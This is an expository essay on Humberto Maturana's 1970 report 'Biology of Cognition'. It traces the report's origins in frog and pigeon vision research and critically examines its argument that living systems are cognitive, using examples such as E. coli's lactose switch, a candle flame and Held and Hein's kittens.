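# Humberto Maturana's "Biology of Cognition" (1970) and the claim that living is cognition

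## How the report came to be written

"Biology of Cognition" is a research report that the Chilean neurophysiologist Humberto Maturana (1928–2021) wrote for the Biological Computer Laboratory, a small research group at the University of Illinois. It is a work of theory, a little over fifty pages long in its usual reprint. Maturana (1970) wrote that "living systems are cognitive systems, and living as a process is a process of ..." He meant this of every organism, including those without a nervous system, such as bacteria and trees.

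The laboratory belonged to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener had launched with a book in 1948. Its basic idea is feedback, in which the result of a system's action returns to the system and corrects its next action. A thermostat, for example, compares a room's temperature with a set value and switches the heating on or off. Homeostasis is feedback in a body, which keeps its temperature or blood sugar roughly steady by counteracting changes. Maturana adopted the word "homeostasis", but in his account a living system keeps its own organization steady.

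Maturana was writing against a view that was common among biologists and still is, that sense organs gather information about the environment and the nervous system stores it in code. In this view, evolution does something similar over a longer time, so that an organism's makeup comes to represent its surroundings. Maturana cited his former teacher, the British zoologist J. Z. Young, as an example. He had talked that way himself ten years earlier, but he now complained that the important words were left unexplained. Biologists hadn't said what it means to "gather information" or what exactly is in the code.

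### Two questions in Santiago

Maturana came home in 1960, after six years of study and research in England and the United States, to a post at the Medical School of the University of Chile. He described what followed in an introduction he wrote alone for *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), a book he shared with the biologist Francisco Varela. He taught general biology to medical students, which raised the question of what the organization of the living is. He also did research on vision, which raised the question of what takes place in perception. The two questions seemed to lead in opposite directions.

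A first-year student raised the question about life in November 1960, according to Maturana's later essay *Autopoiesis, structural coupling and cognition*. He asked Maturana what had begun 3.8 billion years ago that lets us now say living systems began then. Maturana told him to come back in a year.

Textbooks defined living things by a list of properties: reproduction, growth, heredity and response to stimuli. But Maturana could not know when the list was complete without already knowing what a living system was, which was what the list was meant to define. Natural selection did not help either, because he wanted to know what stayed the same in living systems while selection changed everything else. He also could not use purpose or function, because a function describes a system by its place in a wider context, and he wanted to describe living systems as autonomous.

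In his lectures, Maturana tried distinguishing between two kinds of system. Self-referring systems, such as living things, can be characterized only by reference to themselves. Allo-referring systems, such as man-made machines, are characterized by reference to a context or purpose outside them. He was not satisfied with this distinction because it gave no mechanism for the difference. He did not begin to speak of a circular organization, in which a system's processes produce the components that carry out those same processes, until 1969. He coined the word "autopoiesis" for this later.

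### The frog's eye

The question about perception had a longer history. While on leave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Maturana had worked with Jerome Lettvin, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts on the signals that pass along a frog's optic nerve. Most physiologists assumed that the eye sends the brain a kind of copy of the light falling on it, and they studied the eye with small spots of light. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) suspected that such spots were the wrong stimulus for studying a frog's vision.

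They opened a small flap of bone in the frog's skull and used a fine metal electrode to record from single nerve fibers, either in the optic nerve or in the tectum, the part of the brain where those fibers end. They placed a 14-inch-wide aluminum hemisphere around the eye. Magnets held small objects to its inner surface, and the experimenters moved the objects with a larger magnet on the outside. They showed the frog disks, squares, edges and dotted patterns, as well as things it might want to eat or escape.

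Nearly all the fibers fell into four groups. Each fiber was sensitive to one kind of pattern within its own patch of the visual field, and hardly sensitive at all to the general level of light:

- Contrast detectors fire when a sharp edge enters their patch, and keep firing if it stops there. Their patches are the smallest, about 2 degrees across.
- Convexity detectors fire at a small dark object with a curved boundary, and ignore a straight edge.
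- Moving-edge detectors fire at any edge, but only while it moves. Their patches are about 12 degrees wide.
- Dimming detectors fire when the light falls, over patches of about 15 degrees.

The convexity detectors impressed the team most. They waved a color photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye and got no response. When they moved a fly-sized object across the picture, the fiber fired strongly. When they fixed the object to the picture and moved the two together, the response disappeared.

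Each group of fibers ended in its own layer of the tectum, and the four layers formed a stack of aligned maps of the retina. In a few frogs the team cut the optic nerve and waited about three months. The fibers grew back to their original regions and layers. Lettvin and his colleagues concluded that the eye's signals reach the brain "in a language already highly organized and interpreted".

This seriously weakened the idea that the eye sends the brain a copy of the image, but left the idea that it sends information largely intact. In the 1959 paper the frog's eye still "informs his brain about the visual image", though it sends a digest instead of the whole picture. Maturana later explained that he and Lettvin had assumed that there was an objective reality outside the animal and independent of it, and that the animal perceived that reality and used the information to compute suitable behavior.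 The word "detector" implies the same assumption, since one can only detect what is already there.

In a follow-up, *Two Remarks on the Visual System of the Frog*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues conceded that their account included neither color nor shading and was "thereby incomplete".

### Color

Maturana and Samy Frenk turned to studying pigeons in Santiago in 1961. They started with how the birds see form, and the old assumptions caused no problems until 1964, when Gabriela Uribe joined them and they began studying color vision.

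The group found the types of ganglion cell (the retinal cells whose fibers make up the optic nerve) that other laboratories had already described. Many were opponent cells, which fire more in response to one band of wavelengths and less in response to another. The two sensitive regions of such a cell may be separate, overlapping, or one inside the other. But the group could not explain the colors people see from how these cells respond to light.

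Part of the difficulty is well known. The human eye has three kinds of cone, so it reduces any mixture of wavelengths to three quantities, and two different mixtures look identical if those quantities match. The surroundings also affect the color we see. If a red lamp and a white lamp shine on a wall and someone holds a hand in the red beam, the hand's shadow receives only white light but looks blue-green.

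Maturana and his colleagues also observed that an object's geometry affected how the opponent cells responded to it, even though the layout of a cell's sensitive regions was unrelated to the object's shape. They concluded that the nervous system seemed to use geometric relations to tell colors apart. For example, a simplified cell might fire in proportion to the long-wave light in one region minus the middle-wave light in the region next to it. If both amounts rise equally, the firing does not change. The cell's activity depends on a relation between the light in two parts of the retina, and many different combinations of light produce the same relation.

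So they stopped trying to match retinal activity to the stimulus and tried to match it to the color the subject reported seeing. They had to describe the activity of ganglion cells without mentioning the stimulus, and to treat the subject's report as if it represented the state of the whole nervous system. Light from outside would then trigger activity, but the nervous system would determine what that activity was. Maturana wrote that this approach let them generate "the whole color space of the observer". They published the theory in 1968, in what Maturana called "a very unknown article". Enola Gaia's *Bibliography*, an online list of his writings, gives its title as "A biological theory of relativistic colour coding in the primate retina".

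The work tells strongly against the idea that each color corresponds to one kind of light. It does not show that color corresponds to nothing outside the animal. Land (1977), in *The Retinex Theory of Color Vision*, agreed that color is independent of the amount of light energy reaching the eye, and held that it follows the reflectance of objects, meaning the share of the light at each wavelength that a surface sends back. The arithmetic is simple. At a given wavelength, the light *L* that leaves a surface is the illumination *I* times the reflectance *R*. For two neighboring patches under the same lamp,

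*L*₁ / *L*₂ = (*I* × *R*₁) / (*I* × *R*₂) = *R*₁ / *R*₂,

and the lamp drops out. A retina that compares one region with another is therefore well placed to keep track of surfaces while the lighting changes. The relations that Maturana's group found could be the means by which it does so.

The blue-green shadow is awkward for Land's account, because the wall has the same reflectance throughout. A defender can call the color an error by a visual system that usually judges surfaces correctly. Maturana would have rejected the word "error." He drew the stronger conclusion that perception specifies an external reality rather than grasping one. The color work is compatible with this conclusion but does not prove it. The conclusion also depends on his argument that the nervous system is closed, meaning that its activity leads only to more activity within it.

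### Urbana and Chicago

In May 1968 students took over the University of Chile, and Maturana joined them. Ordinary academic work stopped for several months. In September he accepted an invitation to the Biological Computer Laboratory in Urbana, Illinois.

Heinz von Foerster, the director of the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL), had been a technician and radio journalist in Vienna until 1949, when McCulloch brought him into the Macy conferences, the meetings at which cybernetics took shape. He opened the laboratory on January 1, 1958, within the University of Illinois's Department of Electrical Engineering, as Müller recounts in *A Brief History of the BCL* (2000). Its main funders were the US Air Force and Navy, which then paid for a lot of basic research with no military purpose. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who had defended the idea of homeostasis at the Macy conferences,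 and the philosopher Gotthard Günther were professors there. Von Foerster had met Maturana at a conference in Europe and visited him in Santiago in the mid-1960s. The laboratory was probably one of the best places for someone who wanted to do neurophysiology and epistemology at the same time.

Von Foerster also asked him to speak at a symposium in Chicago in March 1969. The Wenner-Gren Foundation for Anthropological Research paid for it, and von Foerster had been the foundation's president for a time. Maturana remembered the subject as the anthropology of cognition, but it was officially called the Symposium on Cognitive Studies and Artificial Intelligence Research. His assignment was the state of the art in the neurophysiology of cognition. He decided to leave out circuits, nerve impulses and synapses, and to ask what must happen in an organism when it cognizes.

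While preparing the talk, Maturana connected his two lines of work. In his teaching he had stopped describing living systems by their purpose or their place in an environment, and in his color research he had stopped describing the retina's activity by the stimulus. Both times he had set aside something outside the system and looked for what the system itself determined. He now concluded that cognition and the operation of the living system "were the same thing". But two subjects may call for the same kind of description without being the same subject, so the claim needed its own argument, and he expanded the talk into the report to supply it.

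### Three texts and two dates

The talk and the report are easy to confuse. The talk was published as "Neurophysiology of Cognition", a paper of about twenty pages in the symposium proceedings, Garvin's *Cognition* (1970). The archive list for the University of Illinois' *Ricardo B. Uribe Papers, 1948-1997* records it as the laboratory's Publication 165, next to von Foerster's paper from the same volume. The report, "Biology of Cognition", is longer and is numbered BCL Report 9.0.

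Letelier (2022), in *Cybernetics in Chile*, dates the report to 1969 and gives its length as 95 pages, whereas the 1980 reprint carries the date 1970. Probably Maturana wrote it in 1969, after the March symposium, and the laboratory issued it the next year. Letelier's abstract also gives the report the title of the talk, "The Neurophysiology of Cognition", although his reference list distinguishes the two.

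Most readers know the report from its reprint in *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (pages 5 to 58), and page references normally follow that version. It is followed there by a 1972 essay in which Maturana and Varela expand its pages on living systems. By the time of the reprint, Maturana's one regret about the report was that he had described the circular organization in terms of causes, as his friends had pressed him to do. He had come to think this misleading, because causality belongs to an observer's description and not to the system described.

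### How the report is built

Maturana wrote the report in short numbered paragraphs. He states the problem, then discusses cognition in general, beginning with the observer and continuing with the living system, evolution and the cognitive process. Next he discusses the nervous system, from single nerve cells to thinking and language, and finally he returns to the observer.

Maturana declined to define "cognition", "life" or "interaction" formally. He would let their meaning "appear through their usage", and he expected the finished theory to justify each of its parts. This is a risky way to argue, because a theory's terms can fit together even if the theory is false. It also lets a defender answer any objection to a single step by saying that the critic has not understood the whole. In practice Maturana was less strict, and he explained many terms clearly enough for a reader to test the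 steps one by one.

The terms "unit of interactions" and "domain of interactions" come up on almost every page. A unit of interactions is anything that can enter into interactions as one entity. Cells, cats and bee colonies are all units, and an observer can also treat part of a thing, or a relation between things, as a unit. In the reprint, Maturana apologized for the word "unit" because he had not known that it does not always mean "unity", a whole. An entity's domain of interactions is the set of all interactions it can enter into, whether or not they happen.

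Lettvin and colleagues noted that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that does not move, though a person beside it can see the food. Seeing a motionless fly is part of the person's domain of interactions but, by their account, not part of the frog's.

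## The argument that living systems are cognitive systems

Maturana makes his case in about five pages of part III, with only a few one-line examples. To make the argument easier to follow, this section uses a longer example that is not his: the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and the milk sugar lactose.

To live on lactose, the bacterium needs a protein that carries the sugar through its membrane and an enzyme that splits it. When there is no lactose, a third protein, the repressor, sits on the DNA beside the genes for the other two, and the cell makes very little of either. If some lactose gets in while glucose is scarce, the few enzyme molecules already present turn a little of it into a closely related sugar. This sugar binds to the repressor, which comes off the DNA, and the cell then makes both proteins in large amounts.

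Laboratories often use IPTG, a synthetic compound similar to lactose, to operate this switch. IPTG also binds to the repressor, but the enzyme can't split it, so the cell gets no food from it.

### The five steps

Maturana argues roughly as follows.

1. A living system is a circular organization. Enzymes in a cell release energy from food and help to build proteins, and some of those proteins are the enzymes. In his words, "the product of their functioning is the same functioning organization that produces them". The lactose enzyme belongs to this circle because it helps to pay for making proteins, including more of itself. Reproduction does not belong to it. A mule cannot reproduce, but it is alive.
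2. The circle keeps returning to the same states, and each state needs certain interactions before the next can follow. "The same" means the same point in the cycle, not every molecule back in its place. When the lactose runs out, the repressor goes back onto the DNA. Something must then bind to the repressor before the cell makes more enzyme, and there must be lactose to split before the enzyme is any use.
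3. The organization therefore implies a prediction that an interaction that happened once will happen again. If it does, the system stays whole and "enters into a new prediction". If it doesn't, the system disintegrates.
4. The prediction is about a class of interactions. The cell will never meet the same lactose molecule twice, but any lactose molecule will do. The class consists of the interactions that let the system keep its circular organization and so interact again.
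5. This makes living systems "inferential systems, and their domain of interactions a cognitive domain". They deal with a new case as they dealt with earlier ones of its kind, which is why Maturana calls their behavior inductive.

He then calls a system cognitive if its organization determines which interactions it can have and it can act within them "with relevance to the maintenance of itself", and he defines cognition as this behavior. The definition does not require representations, beliefs or consciousness, so a bacterium can meet it.

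Lactose and IPTG are a clear example of what Maturana meant by classes of interactions. He said that interactions an organism cannot distinguish may still be different for an observer. A chemist can tell the two substances apart, but they have the same effect at the repressor, and the cell starts making the same proteins in response to either.

The case is also a little messier than Maturana's wording suggests. The two molecules are the same for the repressor but not for the enzyme. Maturana did allow that interactions can be identical for an organism and still affect its parts differently, but then it is hard to say whether the class the cell "predicts" is molecules that bind the repressor or molecules that bind it and can also serve as food. The cell also does not disintegrate when it encounters IPTG instead of lactose. If it has other food, it goes on living and wastes material on a useless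 enzyme.

### Niche and environment

Maturana distinguishes two overlapping domains in an organism's surroundings, the niche and the environment. The niche consists of the classes of interactions the organism can enter. The environment consists of the classes of interactions an observer can enter and treats as the organism's context. The labels on the bottles are part of the environment the chemist observes, but not of the bacterium's niche.

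An organism's niche looks to an observer like part of the environment, but Maturana wrote that for the organism it is its "entire cognitive reality". The niche and the environment overlap only to the extent that the observer, including any instruments, has an organization comparable to the organism's. Maturana added that every niche has parts no observer can reach. He gave no example, and could hardly have done so, because an observer would have to reach such a part to describe it.

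Maturana therefore holds that evolution changes how a lineage maintains its circular organization, and that the lineage's cognitive domain changes with it. Offspring with a changed organization imply different predictions, and they disintegrate if the niche they predict does not exist. Some *E. coli* mutants, for instance, have a broken repressor and make the lactose enzyme all the time, as if lactose were always present. They do well where lactose is plentiful and waste material where it isn't.

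Self-referring systems can also contain other self-referring systems. Maturana counted a honeybee colony as a self-referring system made of bees, which are self-referring systems made of cells. He mentioned in passing that nations belong to the same group. Step 5 would then imply that a nation has its own cognitive domain, a surprising result that he did not discuss.

### What a nervous system adds

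If every organism is cognitive, then cognition cannot come from brains. Maturana accepted this, writing that a nervous system "expands the cognitive domain of the living system" but "does not create cognition".

Maturana thought that organisms without a nervous system interact only with physical events. A cell absorbs a molecule, and an enzyme starts to work. A leaf captures a photon, and a step of photosynthesis follows. When a cat sees a bird, light also changes individual receptors in the cat's eye, but no single receptor detects the bird. The pattern of relations among the activated receptors changes the cat. Maturana called these "pure relations" and thought that a nervous system allows an organism to interact with them.

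Maturana probably drew this line in the wrong place. *E. coli* swims toward sugar by tumbling about until its exposure to the sugar increases, then swimming straight. It is therefore responding to a relation between earlier and later exposure, though it has no nerve cells. Maturana's phrase "without a nervous system (or its functional equivalent)" allows for exceptions, but if a bacterium's receptors count as an equivalent, the line excludes few organisms.

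### Is it really prediction?

Step 3 is the weakest. Let *L* mean that the cell goes on living and *C* that the interactions it needs take place. Steps 1 and 2 establish

*L* → *C*,

that is, the cell goes on living only if those interactions take place. It does not follow that they will take place, or that the cell predicts them. To get *C* one has to add *L*, and the person who adds it is an observer who assumes that the cell will survive. A car needs fuel to keep going, but nobody would say that it predicts a filling station.

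The lactose switch does come closer to real prediction. The cell makes the enzyme before it has gained much from the sugar, in response only to a molecule at the repressor. When that molecule is IPTG, which the cell cannot digest, the enzyme brings no gain, but the cell can survive the error. This matters because a system that always died from its first wrong prediction would hardly be predicting at all.

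But the switch is one mechanism within the circle. *E. coli* keeps many of its other genes on all the time, and a cell with only such genes would still be circular. Every known cell probably regulates itself to some degree, so Maturana's conclusion may be true of all of them. If so, it is true because they regulate themselves, but he tried to derive it from circularity alone.

His later views make the problem worse. In the report he described life as a "closed causal circular process" and as a homeostatic system with a function. He came to regret the causal wording, partly because, as he wrote in the introduction to Maturana and Varela's 1980 book, it hid how much a system's identity depends on an observer picking it out. To show what an observer contributes, he supposed that A acts on B, B then acts on C, and C slows the production of D. An observer who sees the whole chain may say that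 A controls D, which is the same kind of statement as "lactose controls the enzyme," but within the system each component acts only on its neighbors.

He had already treated homeostasis and regulation in this way in a 1978 paper called "Cognition", where he placed both in the observer's description of the whole. Prediction seems to belong there too, because it connects a present state with a future event, and only someone who has both in view can do that. Maturana did not include prediction in his regret, and giving it up would have damaged his argument. If the prediction belongs to the observer, so does the inference in step 5, and perhaps the cognition too.

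### A thermostat and a candle flame

An ordinary thermostat does not meet Maturana's definition of a cognitive system. It acts to keep a room at 20 °C, but its own survival does not depend on the room's temperature. If it instead controlled a fan that kept its own circuits from burning out, it would be acting with relevance to its own maintenance. It would then seem to meet the definition, even though it makes none of its own parts and nobody would call it alive.

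A candle flame is a harder case. Its heat melts the wax, the wax climbs the wick and turns to vapor, and the burning vapor gives off the heat that melts more wax. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, point out that oxygen or nitrogen dioxide will keep a flame burning, while nitrogen and argon make no difference. So the flame has recurring states and needs interactions of a certain class, but no particular interaction within that class. If steps 2 to 4 establish a prediction in a cell, they also establish one in a flame.

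Step 1 does not clearly exclude the flame, because burning produces the hot, reactive fragments of molecules that keep it going. The flame therefore makes some of its components, though not the wax or the wick. The later definition of autopoiesis excludes it more clearly. In the 1978 paper, Maturana required the network to produce its own boundary as well as its other components, and a flame has nothing like a cell membrane. The 1970 report lacks this requirement.

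### The same thing, or one inside the other?

"Living systems are cognitive systems" can mean that every living system is cognitive, as every dog is a mammal, or that living and cognition are the same thing. Maturana's 1970 wording favors the first reading, because he called living "*a* process of cognition". His five steps also go only from circular organization to cognition. He never starts from a cognitive system in part III and shows that it must be alive.

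In 1980 Maturana made the stronger claim that living and cognition are "the same thing", but he did not add the missing half of the argument, that only living systems are cognitive. That half follows if "the maintenance of itself" is read as the maintenance of a circular organization. This reading excludes the self-cooling thermostat, but it also makes the identity true by definition rather than a discovery.

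Maturana's readers disagree about whether life and cognition are identical. Thompson's *Life and mind* (2004) lists John Stewart's papers of the 1990s as defending the identity, and lists Bourgine and Stewart, and Bitbol and Luisi, as holding only that all life is cognitive. Damiano and Luisi's *Towards an autopoietic redefinition of life* defines life as self-production through "cognitive coupling with the environment", which again makes life cognitive by definition.

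Bourgine (2010) holds that a system can be either autopoietic or cognitive without being the other. By the definition he and Stewart used, a system is cognitive if and only if its sensory inputs trigger specific actions that satisfy a "viability constraint", meaning that they keep something within the limits it needs. A network could produce itself without sensing anything, and the self-cooling thermostat senses and acts without producing itself. On this view, all life can still be cognitive, but only if being alive requires more than autopoiesis.

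### Is "cognition" the right word?

The philosopher Margaret Boden objected in 2000 that the thesis confuses cognition with adaptation. According to Thompson, she would use "cognition" more strictly, so that autopoiesis does not automatically involve it. Thompson replies that autopoietic theory treats adaptation as merely a background condition, which an organism meets as long as it has not disintegrated, and cognition as the activity that keeps the organism adapted.

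That separates the two ideas, but it makes adaptation a very weak condition. A bacterium that wastes its resources on IPTG counts as adapted as long as it lives. Maturana wrote in 1980 that adaptation in this sense is "not peculiar to living systems". A leather shoe that molds to a foot has it too. Boden can accept Thompson's distinction and still ask why the remaining activity should be called cognition.

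In *The biogenic approach to cognition* (2006), Pamela Lyon criticizes the habit of taking human cognition as the model and working down from it. She prefers to start from the facts of biology and work up, asking psychological questions as if they were biological ones. In *Autopoiesis and knowing* (2004), she credits Maturana with the first systematic explanation of cognition from biological principles alone since Aristotle, though she thinks it came too early. Her argument for starting from biology is a good reason to study bacteria, but it does not show whether cognition begins with life itself or with something narrower, such as sensing and moving.

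Later research on cells and plants has made Maturana's conclusion much less eccentric. *Discussion on the Relationship between Computation, Information, Cognition, and Their Embodiment* (2023) cites findings of memory, decision-making, learning and anticipation in organisms without neurons. In the case of plants, *In a green frame of mind* (2014) argues, much as Lyon does, that using human abilities as the reference point is "inescapably anthropocentric".

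However, much of this work reaches Maturana's conclusion by relying on the concept of information, which he had ruled out. In *The cognitive cell* (2015), Lyon borrows a definition of cognition from the study of animal behavior, as how animals "acquire, process, store, and act on information from the environment". *On the Chemical Origin of Biological Cognition* (2022) gives the same definition with "living things" in place of "animals". Maturana complained in 1970 that nobody had explained what gathering information means. Evidence that bacteria process information makes them look more like animals, but it doesn't support an argument designed to do without information.

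Researchers also disagree about where cognition starts. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* (2018) calls Bourgine and Stewart's definition contested and describes an alternative from van Duijn and colleagues. They modeled minimal cognition on a common bacterial signaling system in which one protein receives the stimulus and passes a phosphate group to a second, which changes what the cell does. *E. coli* steers its swimming this way. The lactose repressor both receives the stimulus and changes what the cell does, so a strict reading of this standard would count the swimming as cognitive but not the lactose switch.

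Other researchers look for cognitive mechanisms that could also run in nonliving systems. If such mechanisms exist, all life may still be cognitive, but life and cognition are not the same thing. There may also be no single notion of cognition, a suggestion repeated in *Is Empiricism Empirically False?* (2017). Maturana's thesis would then be a proposal about how to use the word "cognition", and biologists could judge it by whether it leads to good research.

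### Does the bacterium have a point of view?

Varela later restated the thesis as "living is sense-making", and Thompson defends it in that form. Sucrose exists whether or not any bacterium is present, but it is food only for an organism that can metabolize it. So an organism, by living, brings significance and value into its world. But a cell can respond to IPTG as a signal even though it cannot use it as food, so a response is not enough to show that the thing responded to has value.

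Under autopoiesis alone, a system either keeps producing itself or ceases to exist, so the theory can't explain how one living state could be better than another. To address this, in 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo added adaptivity, a system's capacity to regulate its own states when they drift toward the limits of what it can survive. This is close to what step 3 lacked. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe such additions as extensions of the original theory, "perhaps even departures" from it.

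Villalobos and Ward think they are departures, and that Maturana was right not to make them. The enactive approach, as Varela, Thompson and Di Paolo call their view, credits organisms with purposes and a perspective, neither of which Maturana granted them. He held that what happens in any system, living or not, depends on the system's own structure, and that outside events only trigger it. Pressing the button on a tape recorder starts the music but does not determine the tune. In this respect a cell is no more self-determining than a tape recorder. Lyon admits to "niggling doubts" about the idea that outside events are only triggers, because when a shark eats a fish, the shark is surely more than that.

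Villalobos and Ward used a candle flame as an example against the enactive view. A flame takes up oxygen and ignores argon, but nobody concludes that it values oxygen. Enactivists have to explain why a bacterium would be different. Adaptivity looks like the best explanation, since a flame short of air only dims, while a bacterium short of one sugar can start making the enzymes to use another.

Maturana avoids that burden, but he ends up with a weaker thesis. Villalobos (2022), in *The Concept of Mind and Cognition in the Autopoietic Theory*, concludes that the theory establishes no intrinsic, necessary link between life and cognition. This fits the 1978 paper, in which Maturana wrote that observers judge cognition by whether an action is effective in some domain. It conflicts with the 1970 report, where a system is cognitive because of its organization, regardless of who observes it. If cognition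 is something observers attribute, someone also has to explain how observers capable of attributing it arise.

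## The closed nervous system and the observer

A bacterium is cognitive by Maturana's definition, but it cannot describe anything. "Biology of Cognition" is itself a description, so Maturana also had to explain how living systems come to describe things. Part IV starts with single nerve cells and works up to an observer, a living system that can describe things, including its own describing.

### A loop without a beginning

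A nerve cell responds to patterns of activity in the cells that connect to it. In many nerve cells, the same kind of pattern produces the same response, whatever caused the pattern. Maturana extended this to the whole nervous system. At any point in it there is only the relative activity of nerve cells, which can only lead to more activity in other nerve cells. He called such a system closed.

The nervous system remains closed even when a nerve cell drives a muscle and so changes something outside the system, because the effects return through the world to its receptors. When a muscle turns the eye, for example, the light on the retina changes, and so does the activity of the receptors there.

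Outside events still matter. A flash of light affects what the nervous system does next, but the system's own structure determines what the effect is. In Maturana's terms, the flash modulates the activity without specifying it. Let *s* be the present state of activity, *e* whatever is happening to the sensors, and *s*′ the next state. Then

*s*′ = *F*(*s*, *e*),

where *F* depends on the structure of the nervous system. Maturana's point is that *F* belongs to the organism and that *s*′ is always another state of nervous activity. However, *e* is still in the formula. Ashby, whom Maturana cites, had a name for this arrangement: a machine with input.

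Maturana thought that an observer decides where the nervous system's input begins, so he rejected describing the system by its inputs and outputs, though he found that description tempting. In *Biology of Language* (1978), he imagined an observer standing in the gap between two nerve cells, to whom one cell's membrane would look like an output and the next cell's like an input. People who watch an animal from outside stand in a larger gap, between its muscles and its sense organs.

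This shows that the loop has no natural starting point, but the two gaps still differ. Whatever crosses the small gap comes from the same animal, while starlight reaches the eye without any action by the animal's muscles.

Maturana also concluded that nothing in a state of nervous activity marks it as coming from outside. In 1970 he allowed exceptions, since the origin may show in accompanying events, in where the activity occurs, or in what happens when the animal acts on it. By 1978 he had dropped these exceptions and wrote that a closed network cannot distinguish perception from hallucination, so only people talking to each other can draw the distinction. The earlier version is easier to defend, because a frog that snaps at a shadow gets no fly, and this affects the frog without any conversation taking place.

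### Flying by instruments

Maturana compared an organism to a pilot who flies and lands in total darkness. The pilot sees only the instruments and keeps their readings within set limits. When he climbs out, his friends congratulate him on a perfect flight and landing, and he is bewildered because he only controlled the readings. On this view, an observer who describes a cat as stalking a bird is in the same position as the pilot's friends.

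Maturana denied that living systems have inputs and outputs. These terms suit allo-referring systems such as machines. A designer gives a machine a job within a larger system, and that job determines what counts as input and output. An organism's muscles, in his account, serve only to hold certain states of its own sensors constant. The organism has inputs and outputs only in the description of an observer who treats it as part of a larger system.

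A machine can also work like the pilot. In the American Society for Cybernetics' *Texts in Cybernetic Theory* (1988), the control theorist William Powers describes a worker who turns a wheel to keep a pressure gauge at 327 pounds per square inch. The worker may not know that the wheel changes the draft in a furnace. Engineers learned to replace him with a sensor, a signal representing the right reading, and a motor that turns the valve whenever the sensed reading differs from that signal. This device also only holds a sensed value steady, so a closed loop does not distinguish living things from machines.

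They differ here in where the set value comes from. The production manager can phone and ask for a different pressure, whereas a living system's set values serve its own circular organization. This difference comes from part III of the report and doesn't depend on the nervous system.

The pilot's readings also tell him more than Maturana's story suggests. He lands safely only because the altimeter reading varies with the plane's height. Maturana himself added in 1978 that the pilot's manipulations result in a flight only if the plane's structure matches the medium. Information theory offers a measure of such a match. If *X* is the height and *Y* the reading, the information that *Y* carries about *X* is

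*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*),

where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the height and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains after a look at the dial. With four equally likely heights and a reliable altimeter, *H*(*X*) is 2 bits, no uncertainty remains, and the reading carries 2 bits.

Maturana held that information refers only to an observer's uncertainty among alternatives that the observer has defined. An observer does have to choose which heights to count as alternatives when measuring the information in an altimeter reading. But the reading varies with height whether or not anyone makes that choice, and pilots rely on that relationship to avoid crashing.

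### Two ways to build a house

Maturana used another illustration against the idea that genes store information about the world. Each of two teams of thirteen workers builds a house. The first team has a leader with a book of plans, which shows the walls, pipes and windows and several views of the finished house. The second team has no leader. Its members start in a line with identical books of instructions, which cover only what to do in a given position and in given relations to one's neighbors and never mention a house. The workers start in different places, so they follow different instructions. Both teams end up with a house, although the second team doesn't know that it is building one.

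Maturana thought the genome was like the second team's book. This describes animal development well, since no gene holds a picture of the finished animal. But the biologists he was arguing with held that organisms accumulate information about their *environment*, and a book with no picture of the house could still reflect the climate. Suppose there were many such teams, and snow had crushed every house with a flat roof. The books still in use would all lead to steep roofs, and a reader who understood them could infer that it snows there.

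Maturana also denied that the nervous system stores representations. He proposed that an animal's first encounter with something comes with a particular internal state, which an observer might call anxiety or uncertainty. When the same kind of encounter happens again, this state does not return, and the animal treats the encounter as known without consulting a stored picture. If the state fails to appear the first time, the result is déjà vu. The proposal is ingenious, but the lasting change that prevents the anxiety is itself a trace of the past, which many people would call a memory.

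### The kittens in the drum

Maturana thought closure was "particularly evident" in an experiment that the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They used ten pairs of kittens, each pair from one litter. Most of the kittens lived in darkness until they were eight to twelve weeks old. Each pair then spent three hours a day inside a striped drum. One kitten walked around in a harness, and a mechanism carried the other through the same movements in a small gondola. Both saw much the same thing, but only the walking kitten changed its view by its own steps.

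Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a shallow drop visible beneath one side and a deep drop beneath the other. Every walking kitten chose the shallow side on all twelve trials. The carried kittens chose the two sides about equally often. They also failed to stretch out their paws when the experimenters lowered them toward a surface, though their pupils reacted normally to light. After two days of running free in a lit room, they behaved normally.

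Maturana concluded that an animal that appears to be handling its environment visually is in fact establishing correlations between its muscles and sense organs. The kitten experiment partly supports him, because it shows that seeing was not enough and that the kittens also had to link what they saw to their own movements.

The kitten experiment does not support closure, though. By Maturana's definition, the carried kitten's nervous system was just as closed as the walking kitten's, so closure cannot explain why only the walking kitten avoided the cliff. A psychologist who believes that eyes supply information can also accept the result, adding that a kitten must move to learn how to use that information. Held and Hein's own model was closer to this view, since it included a store of past movement signals and the sensory changes that had followed them.

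### From orienting to self-consciousness

If nervous systems are closed, language cannot work by passing information from one person to another, so Maturana needed a different account of it. He described two ways one organism can change another's behavior. In the first, as in courtship or a fight, each animal's next move depends on the other's. In the second, orienting behavior, one animal directs another toward something in the other's own cognitive domain. For example, when a bird sees a hawk and calls, the birds nearby dive for cover, and each is then dealing with the hawk rather than the caller. Maturana held that language consists of orienting behavior.

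Maturana thought the usual view, in which words stand for things, could not explain how language began. People would already need signs that stand for things in order to agree on what each word stands for. Orienting requires no such agreement. Animals with similar lives can learn to direct each other with arbitrary sounds, and natural selection can favor the ones that cooperate better as a result.

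In this account, a sentence triggers a change in the listener, and the listener's state determines what the change is. Maturana's example is "They are flying planes," which could be about pilots or about objects in the sky. He wrote that the sentence is ambiguous to an eavesdropper but not to the two people talking, because each has a background that settles the meaning. People tacitly assume that their listeners are identical to themselves, so misunderstandings surprise them. He made an exception for man-made communication systems, whose designers ensure that sender and receiver match.

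Maturana explains misunderstanding better than he explains successful communication. A stranger who asks the way to the station usually gets there. Maturana could attribute this to a shared history of using words like "left" and "bridge", but the directions also have to match the streets. If they don't, the stranger will get lost however well the two people understand each other.

An organism becomes what Maturana called an observer when it can orient toward the effects of orienting behavior. An orienting sound leaves the listener's nervous system in a certain state. If the nervous system can treat that state as a separate thing, the organism can respond with another sound that orients toward it. The organism is then describing a description, and it can go on doing so without end. If it also orients toward itself and describes having done so, it becomes self-conscious.

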